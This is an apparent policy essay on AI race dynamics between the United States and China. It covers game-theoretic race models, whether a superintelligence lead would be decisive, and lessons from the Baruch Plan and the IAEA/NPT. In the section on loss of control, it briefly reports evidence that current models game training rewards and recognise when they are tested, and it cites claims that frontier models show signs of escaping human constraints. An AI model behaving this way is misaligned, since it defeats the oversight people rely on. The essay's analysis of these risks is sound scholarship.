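Armstrong and his co-authors focused on the first column and concluded that ignorance is safest. That column was a fair description of 2013, when nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Governments and companies now know a good deal about their own position, so the useful comparison is between the second and third columns. In the model, openness makes the race safer when enmity is moderate, but more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot.

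*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states. Each gains knowledge at an uncertain rate, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a cautious version, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. In the model, the danger comes from a trailing state that is strongly averse to losing and close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. A state that is far behind gives up, and states that are level have little reason to cut corners, so close races are not always the most dangerous.

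A simplified version with Armstrong's payoffs shows why. Suppose a laggard that waits is sure to lose, which is worth 1 − *e* to it. If it gambles instead, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. The gamble pays when

*we* > *d*(1 − *e*).

With a 10% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster, a laggard with enmity of 0.5 will wait and one with enmity of 0.9 will gamble. Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire, because making a risky technology somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have left alone. Beyond a certain point, though, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk.

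In the last of these models, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compared the same three states of knowledge as Armstrong and added decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. In a common formula from the economics of contests, a state's chance of winning is *x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ), where *x* and *y* are the two sides' performance and *r* is decisiveness. A 10% lead wins 52% of the time when *r* is 1 and 72% when *r* is 10. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety to win if they find they are close. On balance, openness is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

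If two governments believe that a small lead would be decisive, better measurement could lead both to take more risks with safety by showing that they are close. This reasoning is hard to apply to China, whose developers trail by only months in AI models but by a wide margin in compute. They could be the capable laggard in the second race model or the distant laggard that gives up.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled one possible way out of a race, a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but if the prize is large, it works only when the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

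These models help identify which facts matter, but they cannot give a real-world probability of disaster because nobody has measured enmity or *µ*. They also assume that finishing first brings a large prize.

### Whether the first to superintelligence would win everything

The largest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that superintelligence would bring one starts from Segal's point that advanced models could speed up the development of their successors, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The leader could also run a great many copies of its models. If progress sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A state that far ahead might be able to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, which would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

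Fearon rejects the last step. He argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to the summary in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, which gives the rival time. The arithmetic of a disarming strike also supports his view. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers has only a 61% chance of destroying them all. A government would have to be very confident in its new technology to accept a 39% chance of nuclear retaliation.

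Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that a lead would last long enough to use. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese developers to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Espionage would spread knowledge faster still. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a durable lead, but reply that the lead would last only if the returns from self-improvement kept growing, and that the need for electricity and factories would probably slow self-improvement. They concede that a few leads, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines, have lasted for decades because they rest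 on industrial capacity that is hard to copy. The American lead in compute rests partly on such capacity.

They also argue that a temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to develop AI, or threaten annihilation until the rival submits. A government that wants a permanent lead is therefore planning for something close to war.

Rendall and his co-authors are less willing to dismiss the possibility that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and people trying to work out how it might happen may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it isn't evidence that one would occur. It seems most likely that superintelligence would bring a large advantage, but that turning it into lasting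 control over a nuclear power would be very difficult.

Governments may act on the belief that the first to superintelligence takes everything, whether or not it is true. If both believe it, they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff nearer 20 than 5, and inspectors would have to be extremely reliable. If both accept Fearon's view, ordinary inspection might be enough. Secure nuclear forces are therefore useful to an AI agreement, because they limit what a cheater could gain.

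### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and his co-authors argue that racing to superintelligence exposes a state to three dangers, of which two are familiar from earlier arms races.

The first is losing. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the side that started the race.

The second risk is war. A race would push both sides to automate more of their armed forces, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike is a precedent. A race would also make each side less sure of the balance of power and more afraid that it was shifting. Rendall and his co-authors think the risk of preventive war would become serious if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over a lesser threat, the missiles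 in Cuba. They don't claim that preventive war is likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity in data centres that looks harmless. A contest over Taiwan's chip factories could start a war with less provocation. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would deter a dash for superintelligence without war.

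The third danger is that people lose control of the AI. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that a system far more capable than they are will pursue the goals they intend. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training and can often tell when someone is testing them. Building such a system carefully takes longer, so a race favours careless developers. It also encourages secrecy, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will go ahead.

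Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall et al. cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review that found no grounds for extreme confidence either way.

The third danger can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, suppose that any race carries a one-in-four chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 3.75 and a joint race 1.5, while joint restraint is still worth 4, so a state does better to restrain if its rival does too. But it must be 86% sure that its rival will restrain before it does so itself.

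The change happens only when the risk of disaster exceeds one in five. Below that, racing is still the better choice under these numbers, where falling behind is rated no better than disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and his co-authors quote, expect some officials to reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. An agreement therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how bad officials think defeat would be. Shared research on the risk could help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

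### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, and its strongest form is roughly as follows. If China will pursue superintelligence whatever the United States does, and no inspection can yet prove otherwise, American restraint would only change who builds it first. The winner might be a dictatorship that could use it to make its rule permanent. A lead also gives a developer time for safety, because a developer that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can stop for six months to test its system. And a country that is clearly ahead can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

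The formal models support this argument more than its critics usually admit. In Armstrong's model with open information, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. Two democracies that trusted each other could do better by cooperating, but this is not possible with every rival.

But the argument depends on how the leader gets its lead. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge leaks, an American developer that speeds up mostly helps its rivals follow, and the gap stays about the same. Restricting a rival's access to chips is more likely to widen the gap, but in Stafford's model, a determined laggard that is still close enough to catch up may respond by taking bigger risks.

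Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety, and recent evidence that it would is weak. When the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered AI into a range of military systems, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Rendall and his co-authors find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The argument is a reasonably strong case for protecting a lead while seeking an agreement, but a much weaker one for dropping safety rules, since that would give up the safety benefit that justified the lead.

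### What the two governments want

American officials say that they are racing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance", and Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some Democrats agree about the stakes. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

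The Action Plan's reasons are more ordinary than this language suggests. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is far less than ruling the world through superintelligence. The US government also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which it would hardly have done if it believed the winner of the race would take everything.

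The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and his co-authors find that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the paper, concludes that US-linked people and organisations created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from light regulation. China's small orders for H200 chips are further evidence against a race, since a government in one would buy every chip it could.

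Some evidence supports the other side. Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent compute abroad, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret state programme would also be hard to see from outside, so the qualification "at least in public" is important.

The Chinese Communist Party has begun to discuss the dangers of AI. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month. Qiushi is written for party officials,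 so the essay is probably better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreign diplomats. It suggests that the risk of losing control now affects China's payoffs, but it does not show that China would restrain itself, since a government can fear superintelligence and still want to build it first.

On this evidence, China's position looks closer to the Stag Hunt than American officials assume, though nobody outside its leadership can be sure. If it is, American talk of a race could start one by setting off a security dilemma, as Arbel and Tokson warn.

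An adviser who can't tell which game the two states are playing should compare the consequences of guessing wrong. An agreement with strong inspections and penalties would work in either game but may take years to negotiate. Measures that only reassure are quicker and cheaper but would fail if either government were determined to win.

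## Learning from the failed plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed an agreement with inspections and penalties strong enough to restrain even a rival that was determined to win. An international body would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, and the United States would eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The plan is the closest precedent for international control of AI, because influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. How useful the precedent is to an adviser depends on why the plan failed.

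### From Bohr to the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the idea of international control before the atomic bomb had been built. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that in 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Roosevelt mostly came away from their meeting suspecting that Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr thought he had made an impact.

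Officials took up the idea after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed a staged process that would begin with open science and end with converting American bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of this once he realised the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study the problem.

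Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electric power agency. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the bomb project, had the most influence on it.

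### How the authority would have worked

The consultants first looked for a system of inspection but decided that inspection alone would fail. If nations kept their own mines and reactors and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to establish what each plant was really for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argues that inspectors can spot a forbidden activity much more easily than the misuse of a lawful one.

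They therefore proposed to bar every nation from the dangerous activities and assign those activities to an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, and run the reactors and separation plants that made material for bombs. It would also study atomic explosives, so that its staff would be the first to know if a new discovery was dangerous. Nations and companies could still run research reactors, make isotopes and eventually generate power, with fuel leased from the authority. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever the ore was for, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive. Geologists and engineers visiting for other reasons would do much of the inspecting.

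The authority would spread its plants among countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would start far ahead of the others.

The scheme relied on a technique that did not exist. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it would produce power but not explode. They admitted that a skilled country could undo this with enough effort. Other scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and it has never worked.

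The plan would take effect in stages, and the Acheson committee took care to protect American interests during the transition. Negotiators would first receive enough theory to judge the proposals, which the committee thought might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year programme. The authority would get most of the remaining science when it was set up, industrial methods when it took over production, and the design of the bomb last. It would also take physical control in stages, first of raw materials, then of production plants, and finally of explosives. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. In their chapter on the transition, also in Atomic Archive's text, the consultants assured readers that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They expected the American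 monopoly to fade within five to twenty years in any case.

### The terms each side refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to exempt atomic matters from the veto, which let any of the five great powers block action by the Security Council. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

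Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Uranium and dangerous plants** | The authority controls them, though private firms may mine and refine | Nations keep them |
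| **Checks** | The authority's inspectors have free access | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| **Punishment** | No great power can veto it | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

American officials could not accept Gromyko's proposal because it required them to give up the bomb before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building one. They were demobilising their army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and they relied on the bomb to make up for this, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The consultants had already dismissed a simple ban as unrealistic.

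Stalin objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and to losing the veto, his main protection in an organisation where he could expect to lose most votes. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could never guarantee peace.

Much of the argument was about the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

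The Soviet position shifted that autumn, as the historian David Holloway describes from papers in Stalin's archive in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification at all. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though these would sit within the Security Council system. The proposal did not bring the two sides together. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the plan was effectively over. Talks continued until November 1949, according to Wu (1972), *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb that August, and by November the world's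 stock of atomic weapons had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is the order of its stages. It began with a survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could walk away after the survey having given up very little. The Soviet record fits this explanation. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and in 1948 Soviet delegates still had instructions to reject production quotas unless a ban on the weapons came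 with them.

It is harder to say which order of steps would have worked, because when only one side has the bomb, any first step leaves somebody exposed. Inspection had the same problem, since inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned things that Soviet leaders thought would endanger the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments. The Americans never worked out the details themselves, and a 1950 paper in the State Department's published records shows that they had still not spelled out the stages.

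Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race. Holloway warns against reading the Soviet concessions of November 1946 as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin also had reason to look reasonable while denying the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was sure Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb.

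That is strong evidence, but Gromyko explained in his next sentence that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's refusal was partly a response to American policy, and the first two explanations are hard to separate. Nobody offered Stalin a plan under which the United States would disarm early, so we can't know how he would have responded to one. Soviet sources are also much more limited than American ones.

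The remaining explanation for the plan's failure is secrecy and domestic politics in the United States. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic programme at home. The public believed there was a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep. News of a Soviet spy ring broke early that year, although historians disagree about how much the spying changed policy. By the middle of 1946 the administration had largely lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

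American officials also overrated what they would be giving up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Bush and his colleague James Conant had estimated in 1944, roughly correctly, that others could catch up within four years. But officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to give it up.

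All this made the American offer worse than it might have been, but a better one might still have failed. Even without Baruch's changes, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have sent foreigners into the Soviet Union and let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as rough parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. That judgement seems right, and the most important causes seem to have been the conflict over who would be exposed first and Stalin's determination to have a bomb.

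### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals cannot be expected to see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This lesson holds whichever explanation of 1946 is correct, because even a rival more cooperative than Stalin would have reason to refuse such a deal.

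This lesson rules out some tempting proposals, such as a freeze on compute at present levels, which would leave the United States with about seven times as much as China. The order of steps also matters. Outsiders can only roughly estimate China's compute, and that uncertainty gives China bargaining power of the kind Wallace described. If China had to declare all its data centres before the United States limited anything, Chinese officials would probably see the demand as a repeat of Baruch's survey. A plan that required American companies to shut down their largest data centres before inspections began would repeat Gromyko's mistake.

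The precedent also gives little reason to rely on secrecy as an alternative to agreement. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, traced what Soviet spies learned and when. Britain completed its secret study of the bomb's feasibility in July 1941, and Moscow had a summary by September. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the Soviets learned that it could fuel a bomb in March 1943. Ord found that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. Some security measures also revealed information. Soviet physicists guessed that there was an American project when prominent names vanished from scientific journals, and later learned of a serious problem with reactors by noticing that censors had cut a sentence from the second edition of an official report.

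Ord infers that a developer who plans to reach powerful AI first and then stop to make it safe would have almost no time to do so, because rivals would be close behind. One objection is that Soviet intelligence had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers and a wartime alliance with the countries it spied on. Ord partly accepts this but guesses that spying will remain effective.

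Ideas were not enough to build a bomb, however. Spying is usually thought to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but the country still needed four years after Hiroshima to build one. Uranium was a serious constraint, since the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Control of materials delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it, much as export controls on chips seem to delay China's progress in AI.

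The consultants' central idea, to ban an activity so that inspectors need not judge its purpose, transfers less well to AI. Hardly anyone but governments had a use for a uranium plant in 1946, whereas companies all over the world now run data centres for ordinary customers. An international authority modelled on the 1946 plan would have to take over much of a profitable industry, which is also a difficulty for current proposals for a joint international AI project. The line between safe and dangerous uses would also have to be negotiated. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that this was true of nuclear technology too, and that most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line lay. Denaturing is a warning against basing a treaty on a technical method of telling safe AI from dangerous AI that nobody has yet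 made to work.

Other differences make international control harder for AI in some ways and easier in others. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but there has been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers. More nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. But China's developers trail American ones by months rather than years, so the two countries are closer to parity in models, though not in compute, than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946.

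### The limits of a single case

One failure is weak evidence about how often such plans fail. Suppose an adviser thinks it equally likely that they succeed half the time or a tenth of the time. After seeing one fail, the adviser should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 64%. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn less from the outcome, which one large shock could have changed, than from how the people involved reasoned and reacted. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

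The same caution applies to the opposite conclusion, that modest schemes do better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the episode to superintelligence, suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. But the Baruch Plan is only one case of an ambitious scheme failing. Evidence for partial measures has to come from cases where governments tried them, starting with the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

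## Learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed a much weaker arrangement. States would keep their own uranium and reactors, and an international agency would help them use nuclear energy while checking that they did not make bombs. A version of that arrangement has operated for almost seventy years, but its inspections have mostly covered states without nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence about how to restrain two leading rivals.

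### The bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower set out the idea that suppliers would share civilian nuclear technology with states that promised not to use it for weapons. Röhrlich points out that he also wanted to turn public attention away from the bomb and to shape the new international order.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to make sure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. A year later it began paying for training, equipment and expert advice. Its inspectors had little to do at first, because no general treaty obliged states to let them in.

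The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 created that obligation. The five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and open all their civilian nuclear material to the agency's inspectors. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

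The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the superpowers, since it mainly restrained other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop such weapons from spreading further. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

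### How the agency checks

The agency uses safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspections, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each facility sends the agency a list of the type, quantity, form and location of each item of its material. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock, and a shortfall may mean someone has taken material for a bomb.

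Accounting for nuclear material works well for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but less well for powders and liquids. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be out by 80 kg through error alone. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

The agency then compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as trade data and scientific papers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) argues that the system works because of this cross-checking. A state that wants to cheat has to keep several independent records consistent.

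Until the 1990s, inspectors normally visited only the sites a state had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted in 1997, gives them more information and access to more places, but the treaty does not require members to accept it.

The agency cannot punish a state for breaking its safeguards agreement, but if its 35-member Board of Governors finds a violation, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five states with a veto on the Council are the same five that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. On the veto, the system is closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1946 than to Baruch's.

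### States that gave up the bomb and states that did not

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, an analysis of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's prospects, calls this remarkable. The treaty has more than 190 members, and only Israel, India, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. At most six members were seeking a bomb at any one time.

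Several states gave up nuclear weapons or the ambition to build them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and had handed them over by 1996. Argentina and Brazil, which had both shown interest in the bomb, accepted full safeguards in 1994 and joined the treaty later. But in most of these cases, the government decided against nuclear weapons before joining the treaty. Their membership then reassured neighbouring states, and South Africa's decision helped to persuade other African states to join.

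The agency failed to detect a large secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while belonging to the treaty. Some of the programme was right next to buildings that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Additional Protocol was a response to this failure.

In North Korea, the failure was mainly one of enforcement. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States in 1994 seemed to settle the crisis, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty sets no automatic penalty for leaving, and governments have never agreed on a fix for that weakness comparable to the Additional Protocol.

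India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so their nuclear weapons programs did not violate it. But India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with only an assurance of peaceful use. The main nuclear suppliers responded by agreeing on joint export controls. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but had waived nearly all of them by the end of that year.

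Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq. They credit the agency with helping to reverse every violation it discovered except North Korea's. Their praise is somewhat more credible because they oppose copying the agency for AI, but they wrote before the latest events in Iran.

### Iran and the 2026 review conference

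For years the Iranian case went much as the treaty's designers intended. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors found Iran in violation, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and then negotiations followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew, arguing that the deal gave Iran too much with too few checks, and reimposed its own sanctions.

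The agency's board has since found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement again, and the United States and Israel have attacked nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. States accept inspectors partly to show other states that force is unnecessary, and the attacks weaken that reason. Israel's bombing of an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981 raised the same problem. Iraq's later record shows why a hostile neighbour might not trust inspections of declared sites.

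The dispute dominated the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. After four weeks, members failed to agree on an eight-page statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The previous two conferences also failed, in 2015 because the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 because Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

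The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, drew the narrower lesson that a single regional quarrel had blocked each conference and that the conference should not focus on such quarrels. But the trouble seems to go somewhat deeper than Iran, since Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy six months later.

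Failing to agree on a statement doesn't change any country's obligations, and experts have predicted the treaty's collapse since the 1970s. Withdrawals would be a much worse sign. Iran had more reason than most countries to leave, yet in May 2026 it was still negotiating the text. *Durable Institution Under Fire* raises the more fundamental worry that the treaty did well while one or two superpowers dominated, and nobody knows whether it can do so among several competing powers.

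### Whether the treaty made the difference

The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the treaty kept it small, because governments choose whether to join. Many never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted one but signed under pressure from allies or to obtain technology, and inspectors then made building one harder. In some countries, a new government may have regretted its predecessor's signature but stayed in because leaving would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains only governments that want a bomb, and those governments have strong reasons to hide that they want one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains this selection problem.

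Of 13 early statistical studies that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected, six found that treaty members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study, from 2016, dealt with selection more carefully. They estimated how likely each country was, in each year, to have ratified the treaty given its circumstances. They then paired similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Members were also less likely to acquire a bomb.

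Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and governments keen to get nuclear weapons pursued them in 10% of years and other governments in 1%. The same two figures would appear if about 63% of the non-members were keen and fewer than 2% of the members. That would be a very large hidden difference between countries that are similar on the measured factors. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests also suggested that only a large unmeasured difference could reverse their finding.

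Matching also cannot make up for limited data. Few states have tried to build a bomb, and most kept the dates secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS nevertheless considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far. The treaty probably did reduce the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than a comparison of the two percentages suggests, since some unmeasured differences between members and non-members almost certainly remain.

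### Whether civilian aid helped to spread the bomb

The other half of the bargain, help with civilian nuclear technology, may have worked against the first. A state that learns to run reactors and handle uranium also learns part of what it needs to build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof", as even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk.

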